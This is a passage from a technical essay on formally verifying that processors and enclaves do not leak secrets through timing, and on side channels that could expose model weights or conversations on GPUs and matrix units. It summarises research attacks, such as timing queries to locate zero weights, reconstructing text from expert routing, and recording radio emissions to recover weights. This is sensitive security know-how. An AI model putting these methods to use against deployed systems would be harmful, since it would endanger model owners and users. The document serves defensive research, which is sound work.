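The proofs described here are about a chip's register-transfer-level (RTL) design, the code that engineers turn into circuits. This code determines what every register holds in every cycle. More abstract models would be easier to reason about, but Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) warn in *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* that such models can miss small components that leak. They give the example of Foreshadow, an attack that read other programs' data from the L1 cache. Intel responded by flushing the L1 data cache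 whenever the processor switched between programs, but later attacks extracted data from small buffers around the cache, which the flush did not cover.

An RTL design has far too many states to check one by one. Lau (2026), in *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts*, notes that 100 one-bit storage elements allow 2^100 states, or about 10^30. A proof about pairs of runs must cover two copies of the design at once.

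### From four machines to two

The most direct check simulates four machines running the same program. Two are copies of a simple reference processor that executes one instruction per cycle, and they produce the contract traces. The other two are copies of the real design, and they produce the attacker's views. The two machines in each pair hold different secrets. A model checker, software that explores every state a design can reach, excludes programs whose contract traces differ and searches the rest for a difference between the attacker's views. When Tan and colleagues tried this on secure designs, the model checker did not complete any proofs within seven days.

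Much of that effort is redundant. If the real processor computes correct results, it completes the same instructions in the same order as the reference processor, so a checker can read the contract trace from the real design instead of using reference copies. In *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (2023), Wang, Mohr and colleagues proved that checking with or without the reference copies gives the same result for any processor that implements its instruction set correctly. On a simple two-stage processor, dropping the copies cut verification time from 33 hours to less than two.

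The shortcut can miss a leak if the processor is faulty. Suppose a program clears a register that holds a secret, then uses the register in a multiplication whose duration depends on its operands. If a design fault leaves the secret in place, the multiplication leaks it. A check against the reference processor would expose the violation, because the reference traces would be the same for different secrets while the multiplication times differed. The shortcut uses the faulty processor's own trace, which contains the secret, so it would treat the leak as one that the contract allows. Engineers therefore have to verify separately that the processor computes correctly, and they have established methods for doing so.

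### Finding what stays equal

LeaVe, the tool that Wang and colleagues built, looks for an inductive invariant, a statement about the two copies that is true at the start and remains true after every cycle. If the invariant implies that the attacker's views match, they match forever, and the tool never has to follow a long run. LeaVe works as follows:

1. It joins two copies of the design. If one copy completes an instruction before the other, it waits, so that the tool can compare the same instruction in both.
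2. It guesses, for every register and wire, that the two copies hold the same value.
3. It asks an automatic solver for a case in which all the guesses are true and the contract traces agree, but a guess becomes false one cycle later. It discards the guesses that fail and repeats the search until none do.
4. It checks whether the remaining guesses guarantee that the attacker's views match and that neither copy ever has to wait.

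In one of the paper's small examples, the guess that both copies hold the same result fails, as it should, because their secrets may differ. The guesses that the copies are at the same instruction, are in the same stage of execution and complete instructions at the same time all hold up, and together they are enough for the proof.

An attacker can observe a timing difference before the contract trace records its cause. For example, a slow multiplication delays the processor before it completes, but the trace records its operands only on completion. LeaVe therefore checks whether the trace accounts for the difference within a fixed number of later cycles. For a small processor with a slow multiplier, it needed to check 33 cycles ahead.

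Wang and colleagues applied LeaVe to three open-source RISC-V processors with two or three pipeline stages: DarkRISCV, the educational Sodor and the production-quality Ibex. They assumed an attacker who sees when each instruction completes. On DarkRISCV, LeaVe proved that this timing reveals nothing beyond which instructions the program executes. Verifying the most complex designs took less than 25 hours. These were the first proofs that RTL processor designs satisfy leakage contracts, but they exclude interrupts, exceptions and privileged instructions. The only data cache tested was a single-line cache that the researchers added to Ibex.

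If LeaVe reports success, the contract holds, provided the processor is functionally correct. But LeaVe can fail on a secure design because its guesses are too simple, and Wang and colleagues had to supply some more complicated ones by hand. Tan and colleagues found that LeaVe could neither prove security nor find attacks on a simplified out-of-order processor. Such a processor executes instructions as soon as their inputs are ready and later discards those it should not have started.

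### Out-of-order processors

Tan and colleagues designed Contract Shadow Logic for such processors. It also uses two copies of the real design, but the processor's architects add circuitry, called shadow logic, that reconstructs the contract trace from the completed instructions. The shadow logic only observes the design, and engineers remove it before manufacture. Writing it is closer to an architect's normal work than writing invariants is. A commercial model checker then searches for a contract violation or proves that there is none, assuming an attacker who sees the addresses sent to memory and when instructions complete.

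The researchers tested the method on one in-order and three out-of-order processors, along with five added defences against speculative leaks. It proved that every secure design was secure, including those on which the four-machine check had failed. On BOOM, an open-source out-of-order processor, it found attacks that exploit several types of wrong guess. An older method, UPEC, could find only attacks based on types of guess its user had listed in advance. However, UPEC had earlier proved the security of a defence on BOOM that stops the processor from reading memory until it has resolved all preceding branches. That proof relied on invariants tailored to this cautious defence, so verifying a faster one would take considerable new work. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method also still has trouble scaling to more complex processors.

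### Granite's shadow core

Granite does not assume that the processor computes correctly. Lau and colleagues prove this along with the absence of leaks, using the proof assistant Rocq. Their property has the following form, where *x* stands for everything public and *w* for the secret:

```
there is a function F such that, for all x and w:
    view(x, w) = F(x, trace(x, w))
```

If two secrets produce the same contract trace, *F* receives the same inputs, so the attacker's view is the same. The order of the first line matters because *F* must be fixed before anyone chooses the secret. If each secret could have its own *F*, the choice of *F* could carry the secret, and a leaking processor would pass.

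To construct *F*, Lau and colleagues use a second copy of the processor, the shadow core, which never receives any secrets. Its data memory contains dummy values such as zeros. It fetches the same program as the real core, but wherever secret data could affect timing, it uses the value from the contract trace instead. The trace supplies the outcomes of branches, the addresses of memory accesses, whether a factor in a multiplication is zero, and the values that a program writes to two registers controlling interrupts. They then prove that if the two cores match in everything that affects timing in one cycle, they still match in the next. The real core therefore always has the same timing as a core that never receives the secrets.

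The fourth item was missing from the original contract. When an interrupt arrives, the processor jumps to an address stored in one of these registers, so a secret stored there can influence which instructions run next. Lau and colleagues noticed the omission because they could not complete the proof without adding the item. An earlier project that verified constant-time software for RISC-V had missed it too. A hardware proof can therefore correct the contract programmers rely on, as well as check the chip.

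Interrupts raise the same refinement problem as the earlier random-number function. A processor may choose how many more instructions to run before handling an interrupt, and a faulty processor could base that choice on a secret. Granite requires the choice to depend only on public information.

The verified processor has four stages and predicts branches, but it executes instructions in order and runs one thread. The proof assumes a model of the memory system, so it does not cover the inside of a cache. It also assumes that a 200-line program correctly translates the design into the standard hardware language SystemVerilog. The modular structure makes some changes easy. For example, adding a branch predictor took less than a day and did not affect the specification.

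| Method | Processors | Human work | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeaVe | Three in-order designs | Little; some extra guesses | Assumed |
| Contract Shadow Logic | One in-order and three out-of-order designs | Writing the shadow logic | Assumed |
| Granite | A four-stage in-order design | Writing the specification and proof | Proved |

Lau and colleagues criticise the two more automatic methods because anyone relying on them still has to trust or audit the RTL. The objection is fair, but a manufacturer that already verifies that its processors compute correct results could add one of these methods with much less effort than a Granite proof would need. All of the verified designs are far simpler than the processors in a model server.

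### Enclaves that behave like separate machines

The attacker in these contract proofs can influence the victim's starting state, but only watches while the victim runs. A program on a neighbouring core can also compete for memory throughout the victim's run. Lau's thesis gives the example of a cloud server that holds one customer's model weights while running another customer's code.

Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues (2024), in *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, proved that a RISC-V design with two four-stage cores isolates programs in this situation. They call each protected program an enclave, and their method MTIsolation. Its specification describes imaginary machines, one for each running enclave. Each machine has its own core, caches and memory, and an "air gap" separates it from the others, apart from any communication that the policy allows.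 The chip is secure if nobody outside can distinguish it from these machines:

```
there exist separate machines M0 and M1 such that,
for every behaviour of the outside world and in every cycle:
    outputs(chip) = combined outputs(M0, M1)
```

The specification requires that M0's timing not depend on M1's enclave, but it does not fix M0's speed. The researchers built M0 by removing the circuits that serve only the other core from the real design. For circuits that serve both cores, they proved that the other core's part has no effect. They then showed that the chip and the separate machines stay in step from cycle to cycle.

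This specification does not list the components that might leak. M0 and M1 share no cache or memory controller, so any interference through a shared cache or controller would make the chip differ from them, even if nobody had discovered that type of leak. Similarly, Wistoff and colleagues got fence.t to work only after they stopped listing what to clear. The MTIsolation specification is also short, at about 280 lines, and a reader can check it without studying the processor.

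When an enclave exits, the specification discards the machine it ran on and gives the next enclave a new one. Only the old enclave's memory, register contents and request for what to run next survive. Keeping the registers lets one enclave pass arguments to another, but it also means that a program must clear any secrets from them before it exits. The real chip can't replace its core, so it finishes the instructions in progress and flushes its caches and other microarchitectural state. The researchers proved that the result behaves exactly like a new machine.

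### Memory under isolation

Each enclave has its own region of memory, and a hardware monitor blocks requests outside it. Two enclaves can share a region called a mailbox, but only one running enclave can hold it at a time. A front end could write a query into a mailbox, but the enclave with the weights could read it only after the front end had exited. This avoids the leak that Sethu measured with shared buffers, but it prevents the two enclaves from exchanging data while both are running.

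Both cores share a memory that accepts only one request at a time. If the chip served requests as they arrived, each core could detect the other's activity from its own delays, so the design gives each core fixed clock cycles for its requests. One core cannot use the other's cycles, even when the other has nothing to read. This closes a channel that time protection on seL4 leaves open.

Lau and colleagues report no measurements of how much the isolation slows programs down, but the design has several drawbacks. A core can't use more than its fixed share of memory bandwidth, which would seriously limit a program that has to read a large set of weights repeatedly. Enclaves can't share read-only memory, so each needs its own copy of common libraries. In the version with caches, the chip clears them one line per cycle at every switch.

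The proof also took a lot of human work for such a small chip. The basic design has about 2,400 lines of code, and its modular proof has about 13,000. Adding four small caches took three to four weeks and increased the proof to nearly 18,000 lines, although the proofs about the cores and the monitor did not change. An automatic solver checks the properties that concern a single clock cycle, usually in under a second each. The proof assistant takes the solver's answers as assumptions, so the result depends on the proof assistant, the solver and an unverified translation step all being correct.

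### What an isolated enclave can still reveal

The theorem guarantees that an attacker on the same chip learns no more than one on a separate machine could. Like time protection, it does not cover delays in the model's answers, which constant-time programming has to address.

MTIsolation also permits some information to pass between enclaves. If an enclave needs a region that another is using, it has to wait, which reveals that the other is running and when it stops. In the basic design, enclaves decide when to exit, so a malicious component in the enclave with the weights could signal to a waiting program by exiting early or late. Lau and colleagues suggest a time limit, which would stop an enclave from running forever but not from exiting early. To close this channel, the chip would need to switch at times that do not depend on what the enclaves do, as time protection does on seL4.

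Even constant-time enclaves can leak through the duration of a flush, because MTIsolation does not require the padding that time protection uses. The researchers could add it but warn that the overhead may be unacceptable. Lau proposes combining MTIsolation with Granite to prove that a constant-time program does not leak its secrets on a shared chip. The existing proofs are for different processors, and Granite's processor would first need a verified flush instruction.

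### Proofs for one program on one chip

A contract has to cover every program a processor might run. Some projects instead verify a single program together with the hardware that runs it. One of them, Knox, is for hardware security modules, which are small devices that hold keys and answer a limited set of requests. Knox checks the circuit against a specification of those requests, using a form of refinement designed to preserve confidentiality. The circuit must give the right answers and reveal nothing more through its timing. Knox's successor, Parfait, verifies a specific program on PicoRV32, a minimal RISC-V core.

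These proofs can skip the general contract between software and hardware. Lau explains that Parfait follows one program symbolically, using symbols for unknown values so that it covers many inputs at once. On a simple processor, it can continue for millions of cycles because it doesn't have to cover other programs. But the proof applies to only one combination of software and hardware. With a contract, an engineer can replace the program without verifying the processor again.

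A complete model server is much too large for this approach, but the device that holds the decryption key for its weights might be small enough. This device could check that a server is authorised and then release the key to it. A proof would show that the device's timing did not reveal the key to anyone else, but it would not protect the key or the weights once the server had them.

### Testing closed chips

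All of these proofs require the RTL. Reineke notes that commercial designs are typically closed, so outsiders cannot formally analyze them. This is one reason researchers work on open RISC-V processors.

Outsiders can still test a finished chip against a contract. They choose a program and two inputs that produce the same contract trace, run the program on each input and compare what an attacker could measure. If the measurements differ by more than noise can explain, the chip violates the contract. Lau's thesis cites Revizor, which tests closed processors against contracts that cover speculative execution, and a later project that uses random tests to search for speculative leaks.

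Testing can disprove the contract, but only if somebody tries a pair of runs that violates it. The small processor in the previous section finishes a division early if the divisor is 0 or 1. A random 32-bit divisor has one of these values about once in two billion tries. A sensible tester would try 0 and 1 on purpose, but this works only for leaks that the tester can anticipate.

Other leaks appear only after a long time. A designer could make flushing a cache almost instant by labelling each line with the number of the current turn and ignoring lines with older numbers. The counter eventually overflows and starts again, and lines left over from a much earlier turn then look valid. With a 32-bit counter and a new turn every millisecond, this would first happen after about 50 days. Lau and colleagues warn that testing might miss this fault in the design, and so might a model checker that examines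 only a limited number of cycles. Their specification rules out this fault, because a new machine could not contain another enclave's old data.

Testers of a closed chip also cannot see or fully control its hidden state, so they can only try to give both runs the same starting state by running the same instructions beforehand. They may miss a difference of a few cycles that an attacker with better equipment could detect. Passing many varied tests makes a contract more credible, but anyone who relies on that contract in a confidentiality proof should state it as an assumption.

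### Confidential computing and accelerators

Many cloud customers rely on a different kind of hardware protection, confidential computing, which keeps a program's memory secret even from the cloud provider that operates the server. Lau uses its history to argue that designers have to address timing channels from the start. Intel's SGX, an early system of this kind, excluded microarchitectural side channels from the attacks it was meant to stop. The Foreshadow attack then extracted the cryptographic keys that SGX's security depended on. According to Lau, the newer systems from AMD, Intel and Arm include measures against timing attacks but still leave timing channels open. A customer who puts model weights on such a server therefore cannot assume that confidential computing will stop them from leaking through timing.

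None of the contract or isolation proofs above covers an accelerator. Lau lists accelerators, memory hierarchies and systems that combine different kinds of processor as future work, and expects that specifying the individual parts will be the main difficulty. Better tools, including AI, should help with the proofs themselves.

Granite in particular would be hard to apply to an accelerator. Its method relies on deterministic hardware, and Lau says it isn't yet clear how to extend it to chips whose parts run on different clocks, as large chips commonly do. Granite also covers only a single thread and assumes its model of memory is correct, whereas a GPU runs thousands of threads that compete for memory. A contract for a GPU would have to specify which details of that competition may leak.

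The air-gapped specification may be easier to adapt because it doesn't require a proof that the processor computes correctly. A manufacturer could divide an accelerator into partitions and prove that each behaves like a separate chip. It would need to give each partition fixed access to memory and flush any hardware the partitions take turns using, which would reduce performance somewhat for customers. If the design is closed, only the manufacturer can start such a proof, but it could publish the specification and let independent evaluators check the proof against the RTL.

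## Whether an accelerator's time and power depend on the weights

None of the proofs described so far covers an accelerator, so we have to examine the program it runs and then look at measurements. As in the first section, we compare two sets of weights that give the same answers to the same queries, but here they also have the same shape.

### One decoding step of a dense transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which produce an answer one token at a time. Producing one token is called a decoding step. In a dense transformer, every token passes through the same matrices, with no choice between experts. A step looks roughly like this:

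```
fetch the stored vector for the latest token
for each layer:
    multiply by the attention matrices
    combine the result with stored data from every earlier token
    multiply by the feed-forward matrices
multiply by the output matrix to score every possible next token
choose the next token
```

The model's number of layers and the sizes of its matrices determine how often each loop runs and which addresses each multiplication reads. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 16,384 columns holds about 134 million weights, and the accelerator can read them in the same order whatever their values. The amount of data from earlier tokens depends only on the length of the text so far.

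The first line uses an address that depends on the weights, because the model chose the latest token. But both sets of weights have given the same answer up to this point, so the address is the same in both runs. The last line needs more care because many servers pick at random among the highest-scoring tokens, and a program that sorts only the likely candidates does more work when there are more of them. A constant-time version would process the whole vocabulary every time.

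With that change, a dense transformer satisfies the rules on branches and addresses, apart from what the policy already releases. The remaining rule is about instructions whose duration varies with their operands. Every weight is an operand of a multiplication, and the timing guarantees from Intel, Arm and RISC-V do not cover an attached GPU, so only measurement can show whether a GPU's multiplication time depends on the numbers being multiplied.

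### The same multiplication with different weights

In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) report finding by accident that the time a GPU takes to multiply matrices can depend on the values of the weights. They were comparing two ways of moving data between GPUs, and the multiplications ran faster with one of them because the two test programs had filled the weights with different values. The researchers then timed multiplications on a single Nvidia B300 GPU, changing only the weights. The table shows the median times for one large multiplication and for eight that the GPU runs as a group, as it would for a mixture-of-experts model.

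| Weights | Group of eight | One multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Random, normally distributed | 31.1 ms | 24.7 ms |
| Random, uniformly distributed | 31.7 ms | 25.8 ms |
| Random sign, fixed size | 26.0 ms | 24.2 ms |
| All the same number | 20.6 ms | 24.4 ms |
| All zeros | 18.9 ms | 19.4 ms |

Zeros cut the time by 39% for the group and by 21% for the single multiplication. A model's shape therefore does not fully determine how long this GPU takes.

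The effect is probably much smaller between two real models, because nobody serves a model whose weights are all zero. Tao and colleagues did not compare two trained models, but the two kinds of fully random weights are a fairer comparison, and their results differed by only 2% for the group and 4% for the single multiplication. Tao and colleagues' figures come from one run with five timed repetitions of each case, always in the same order.

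### How data can change the clock speed

Tao and colleagues could not identify the cause, but their most plausible explanation starts with power use. A circuit uses energy when its bits switch between 0 and 1, so a multiplier uses more when each new number differs in many bits from the one before. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) found that a GPU's power draw depends less on the numbers in a matrix than on how much they change from one row or column to the next.

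GPUs also have a power limit, which is about 1,000 watts for Nvidia's B200. When a computation reaches the limit, the GPU lowers its clock speed and voltage until it is drawing no more than the limit allows. The same number of clock cycles then takes longer. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, give a simple approximation for a computation that keeps the GPU at its limit:

```
time ≈ energy used / power limit
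```

Suppose a multiplication uses 10 joules with one set of weights and 9.9 joules with another. If the accelerator draws 1,000 watts in both cases, the first takes 10 milliseconds and the second 9.9, even if both take the same number of cycles. Someone who could repeat the measurement often enough might detect the difference.

Liu and colleagues showed that a program can take more cycles and still finish sooner. Their rewritten matrix multiplication for the B200 took 0.6% more cycles than the best version in Nvidia's library, but it used 5.6% less energy and ran 5.19% faster. They changed the program, not the data, but the result matters for any proof whose observer counts cycles, because such a proof can be correct while a customer with an ordinary clock still sees a difference.

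Two earlier experiments that Tao and colleagues cite suggest that data affect running time as well as power when a chip is near its power limit. In one, an Nvidia A100 drew 67% more power when it multiplied random numbers than when it multiplied fixed ones, and ran about 4% slower. Its power draw was close to the limit. In the other, different data changed the power draw by almost 40%, but the average running time stayed the same to within microseconds. The researchers had chosen a matrix size that kept the A100 below its power limit.

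Tao and colleagues also ran B300 GPUs at their power limit by using very large matrices. The typical clock speed fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz, and the GPUs did about 15% less work per second. However, they did not record power or clock speed in the run that changed the weights, so they have not confirmed that the data affects running time through power and clock speed.

The size of the effect probably also depends on whether the GPU is processing the prompt or generating tokens. Processing a long prompt involves large matrix multiplications, which often push the GPU to its power limit. Generating tokens one by one involves less arithmetic for each weight the GPU reads, so the GPU may stay below that limit. If so, the delay before the first token would reveal more about the weights than the delays between later tokens.

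An operator could fix the clock at a speed low enough that no data would push the GPU to its limit. This would slow every query and might not make timing completely predictable. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) describes a test in which four A100 GPUs trained a model together with their clocks fixed, and some still took longer than others to do the same work. This shows that a fixed clock setting does not guarantee a fixed time, though the variation is not evidence of a leak.

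Fixing the clock also leaves other signals. *Hot Pixels* (Taneja, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between speed, power and temperature. When one of the three reaches a limit, the data affect the other two. For example, in a laptop without a fan, an Apple chip settled at 2.8 GHz for one kind of addition and 3.0 GHz for another. In a laptop with fans, the same type of chip ran both at 3.2 GHz but drew different amounts of power. Whether a program leaks through its timing can thus depend on the cooling, which no model of an instruction set or a chip's logic includes.

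Researchers have already exploited this effect to obtain other secrets. *Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack* (2022) describes extracting encryption keys from ordinary processors. Taneja and colleagues used the effect to recover images from other websites in Chrome and Safari, whose developers had tried to make the relevant code independent of its data. They also found that data affect power, clock speed and temperature on separate graphics cards, but they did not try to recover a model's weights.

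### Skipping zeros

A chip can save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero, since they add nothing to a sum. The time then depends on how many of the numbers are zero, and these numbers may include weights and the values that the model calculates along the way. Two models can reach the same answer with different numbers of zeros, so zero skipping reveals information that the released answer does not, which is more than the policy allows.

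The clearest evidence comes from Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix unit inside the cores of recent server processors. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) timed a program that performs 1,000 multiplications on AMX. The program took 54,005 cycles when none of the numbers were zero, 45,953 when half were and 38,747 when all were.

They then attacked a network with a single layer. Another program on the same server sent the network queries, timed the responses, and worked out which of 64 weights were zero. This took 50 minutes and did not reveal the values of the other weights. The timing differences were large enough to measure mainly after the matrix unit had been idle. Keeping the unit active would remove most of the signal but use 2.6–12.3% more power.

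Dizani and colleagues suspect the unit skips zeros. They also found signs that it has its own clock, which takes longer to adjust for some data than for others. Fixing the processor's main clock did not stop the leak, so an operator can't rely on that setting to protect the weights.

It is less clear whether Nvidia's GPUs skip zeros, though *FeatureBleed* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) reports that they do. The researchers timed small networks that used private records as part of their input, and the attack revealed information about those records rather than the weights. From an A100's response times, the network's answers and other known data, they identified with 70.3% accuracy which of ten surgical procedures a record contained.

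Asher and colleagues' explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier A100 experiment, in which changing the data did not change the running time. Their locked-clock measurements come from Intel's matrix unit, not the GPU. Tao and colleagues also note that the public interfaces for GPU matrix multiplication do not mention skipping zeros, and they do not interpret their own results that way. The leak that Asher and colleagues measured on the A100 may be real even if it has another cause.

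Intel and Nvidia confirmed the findings of Asher and colleagues but said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, and both recommended software defences. A specification for protecting model weights therefore can't assume that these manufacturers promise data-independent timing.

Large language models may be less exposed than the small networks in these tests. Many older networks use the ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero. The Olmo models that Tao and colleagues work on use a smoother function that almost never returns exactly zero, so a chip could skip few calculations. The exposure grows if developers set many weights to zero to reduce the computation a model needs, because the positions of the zeros are then part of the secret.

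### Expert routing

In a model like Kimi K3, the released answer does not determine which experts the router chooses. If we swap experts 3 and 7, along with the router weights that score them, the new model gives exactly the same answers. But whenever the original reads the memory of expert 3, the new one reads the memory that used to hold expert 7. An observer who sees the addresses can tell the two models apart, so noninterference fails even when the policy permits releasing the answer.

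We can calculate the most that one choice could reveal. If a layer selects 8 of 256 experts, the number of possible selections is

```
C(256, 8) ≈ 4.1 × 10^14
log2 C(256, 8) ≈ 48.5 bits
```

for each token in each layer. For Kimi K3, which selects 16 of 896, the ceiling is about 112.5 bits.

An attacker would learn far fewer new bits about the weights than the ceiling, which assumes that every combination of experts is equally likely and that no layer's choice helps to predict another's. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) studies gpt-oss-20b, an open model that selects 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. The ceiling for this model is 363 bits per token, but the paper estimates at most 206 from the selections the model actually made. This is still too high, because it adds up the layers as if they were independent.

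Those 206 bits also describe the text, not the weights. Nuriyev and Kulp kept the model fixed and varied its input text, so their estimate measures how much the selections differ between tokens. They trained a second network to reconstruct the text from the selections alone, and it recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. Anyone who can observe the routing may therefore be able to read customers' conversations, even if the weights stay secret.

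An attacker who already knows the text can learn something about the weights from which experts the router selects. In a typical design, the router scores each expert and selects the highest, so a selection reveals only that every chosen expert scored higher than every other expert, not by how much. Repeating a query adds nothing, and after many queries the earlier comparisons already imply most of the new ones. Some facts remain hidden however many selections the attacker sees. For example, doubling all the weights in one layer's router would not change which experts that layer selects.

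The router is also a tiny part of the model. In one Olmo configuration, each layer has 48 experts and represents a token with 2,560 numbers. From those sizes, I calculate that each layer has about 123,000 router weights and about 944 million expert weights. The expert weights affect routing only by changing the inputs to routers in later layers.

Researchers have observed routing on real hardware, but only with access to the hardware running the model. *MoEcho* (2025) describes an attack on an Nvidia A6000 GPU that revealed how many tokens each expert handled and most of the order in which the experts ran. The attack used the GPU's performance counters and a cache of address translations that programs on the GPU share. In *GATEBLEED* (2025), Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues identified the chosen expert with 100% accuracy in a test on Intel's matrix unit. Their program ran on the same core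 as the model, and the attack depended on the experts using the matrix unit differently.

A remote customer sees less. If all experts are the same size, each token needs the same amount of arithmetic whichever experts the router selects. Timing can still vary because a server processes many tokens together and has to wait for the busiest expert.

Processing tokens together also partly hides which experts were chosen. If the server handles 256 tokens at once and each expert is equally likely to be selected, Kimi K3 uses about 99% of the experts in each layer. An observer then learns little from whether an expert was active but may still learn from how many tokens it received. *CipherGenome* (2026), which describes a system for running a genetics model on encrypted data, measured the leak from token counts. Using only those counts, a simple classifier identified which of 16 groups of organisms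 a genome came from with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

A server can hide the counts by giving experts dummy tokens. In the genetics system, padding every expert to match the busiest one in its layer reduced the classifier's accuracy to 8.9% and required 1.38 times as many slots. Complete padding removed the leak but required 2.71 times the resources. Padding a large batch takes far fewer resources than reading every expert separately for each token, because the batch already needs most of the experts. The overhead on an ordinary GPU server could differ from the overhead in a system that works on encrypted data.

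### Early exit, speculative decoding and stopping

Some models save time by stopping at an early layer once a confidence score for the next token is high enough. Two sets of weights can produce the same token after different numbers of layers, so the exit point reveals information about the weights that the token does not. In a model with 24 layers, the exit point carries at most 4.6 bits per token.

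Those few bits can be sensitive because models tend to be more confident about data they were trained on. Kalyanapu and colleagues used early exits in a transformer to infer, with 81% accuracy, whether a particular example had been in its training data. Intel's matrix unit switches off parts of itself when idle, which can make its next multiplication take up to 20,000 cycles longer. A program on the same core can therefore detect whether the model has used the unit recently. Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the most serious versions of the attack.

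Speculative decoding uses a small model to speed up a large one. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together and keeps those it accepts. The tokens may then reach the customer in bursts, and the size of each burst reveals how many drafted tokens the large model accepted. If the small model drafts four tokens at a time, the large model can accept anywhere from zero to four, so each check reveals at most 2.3 bits.

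Whether this reveals anything new depends on how the server chooses tokens. If it always picks the highest-scoring token, the large model accepts drafted tokens as long as they match its own answer. Anyone who has the small model and the answer can then calculate the size of each burst, so the timing reveals nothing about the large model beyond the answer itself. But if the small model is secret, the bursts reveal something about its weights.

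Servers that choose tokens at random leak more. In the standard method, the server can reject a drafted token only if the large model assigns it a lower probability than the small model did. A rejection therefore reveals something about the large model's probabilities that the finished text does not show.

The last of these exceptions is when the model stops. Customers who receive every token can count them, so they learn nothing new from the part of the delay that comes from the answer's length. But many services hide the model's reasoning tokens, and two sets of weights can give the same visible answer after different amounts of hidden work. The total delay then reveals information that the answer does not, unless the policy also releases the number of hidden tokens, for example on the customer's bill.

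### Measuring power and radio emissions

Power and electromagnetic measurements can reveal much finer detail than timing, because they are taken throughout the computation. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recorded the radio signals that two Nvidia GPUs emit as they work.

| | Close to the chip | At a distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Jetson Orin Nano, for embedded devices | RTX 4090, for desktop computers |
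| Model | Image network with two layers | Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model |
| Access | Probe held at the exposed chip | Antenna 25 cm away, or 100 cm away behind glass |
| What the attacker needed | Control over the inputs, most of them set to zero | Known inputs and seven known neighbouring weights |
| Recordings | 100,000 or 300,000 per weight on average (the paper gives both) | One million at 25 cm, two million at 100 cm |
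| Result | All 288 weights in the first layer | Low ranks for the correct values of individual weights |

In the test at 100 centimetres, the researchers ranked 5,106 possible values for each of three weights. The correct value came first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. The signal also clearly showed how many tokens the model generated, so a person nearby could learn the length of someone else's answer.

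Horvath and colleagues say that their attack from a distance is not yet practical. They estimate that an attacker without the seven known weights would have to search up to 2^44 combinations, or about 18 trillion, for every weight, and even this small model has about a billion weights. But the attacker might not need all of them. Companies often adapt an open model by training a small set of additional weights, and someone who has the open model needs only those additions.

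Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to prevent the attack from a distance. Shielding is less reliable against somebody who can open the device, but that person may have easier ways to get the weights. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites earlier work that reconstructed a model exactly by recording the data that travelled between a computer and its GPU. It adds that confidential computing controls access to GPU memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted. Measuring emissions is therefore most useful to an attacker who can get near a server but cannot connect anything to it.

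A leakage contract could cover power as well as timing by stating what each instruction may reveal through the energy it uses. The attack by Horvath and colleagues suggests that a GPU's contract could include the number of bits that change when a new result overwrites an old one in a register.

Ordinary matrix multiplication would fail under this contract because its intermediate results depend on the weights. One remedy is masking, in which a program splits each secret into random parts that individually reveal nothing, then computes with those parts. Cryptographic programs already do this. Splitting every weight into two parts would at least double the number of multiplications, and the steps between them would need more complicated protection.

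### Recovering the architecture or the weights

Reports that an attack "extracted a model" can mean very different things. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys attacks on neural networks and sorts them by whether they target the architecture, the weights or the inputs. The architecture, which is the list of layers and their sizes, strongly affects timing and memory use. Several of the surveyed attacks recovered it from shared caches or from delays when a GPU switched between programs.

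An attacker who knows the architecture can build a network of the same shape but still lacks the trained weights. A specification for protecting the weights can therefore treat the architecture as public, if the model's owner agrees, and require only that timing does not depend on the weights. In a dense transformer, the largest and most easily measured timing differences come from the architecture, so the proof does not have to show that they are hidden.

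Mohammadi and colleagues also discuss attacks that recovered weights, including BarraCUDA, which used electromagnetic signals from an Nvidia GPU. According to Horvath and colleagues, BarraCUDA required millions of recordings, many more than their own close-range attack. Both attacks were on small GPUs, with the probe very near the chip.

Timing alone can reveal information about individual weights, as well as coarse properties such as the number of layers. Dizani and colleagues used timing to locate individual zero weights, which is more specific than counting them. *Leaky Nets* (2021) recovered models and inputs from small embedded processors with simple timing and power measurements. Some of those processors perform floating-point arithmetic in software, where the time can vary with the numbers.

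The claim holds up better for large models on data-centre GPUs. None of these timing attacks recovered the value of a single weight from such a GPU. At the rate Dizani and colleagues achieved, about 77 weights per hour, finding out which of Kimi K3's 2.78 trillion weights are zero would take around four million years. Better attacks could be much faster, but they would also have to separate the effect of one weight from that of billions of others.

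Neither the slow rate nor the lack of a known attack is a proof, and the B300 measurements show that at least some weights change the timing. A provider using this type of GPU can argue that the leak is small, but not that the weights have no effect on timing.

### Accelerators with a fixed schedule

A much stronger claim could be possible for accelerators that leave scheduling to the compiler. A GPU schedules groups of threads as it runs, and its memory requests may have to wait for one another. On Groq's chips, the best-known examples of compiler-scheduled accelerators, the compiler assigns each operation to a particular part of the chip and a particular clock cycle before the program starts. The chips have no cache that might make a read faster or slower, because the program controls the on-chip memory directly.

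For a dense transformer on such a chip, the cycle in which each operation happens depends only on the program and the length of the text:

```
schedule = F(program, length)
```

The weights do not appear in *F*. To prove that the chip follows this equation, its designers would have to show that no operation takes longer for some numbers than for others and that no signal controlling the schedule depends on the data. They could label the weights as secret in the RTL design and check that no secret reaches a control signal, much as Jasmin's checker does for programs. The proof would not need to describe cache contents or the order in which thousands of threads compete for memory. Because the hardware would be deterministic, the proof would also avoid one of the difficulties Lau sees in applying Granite to accelerators.

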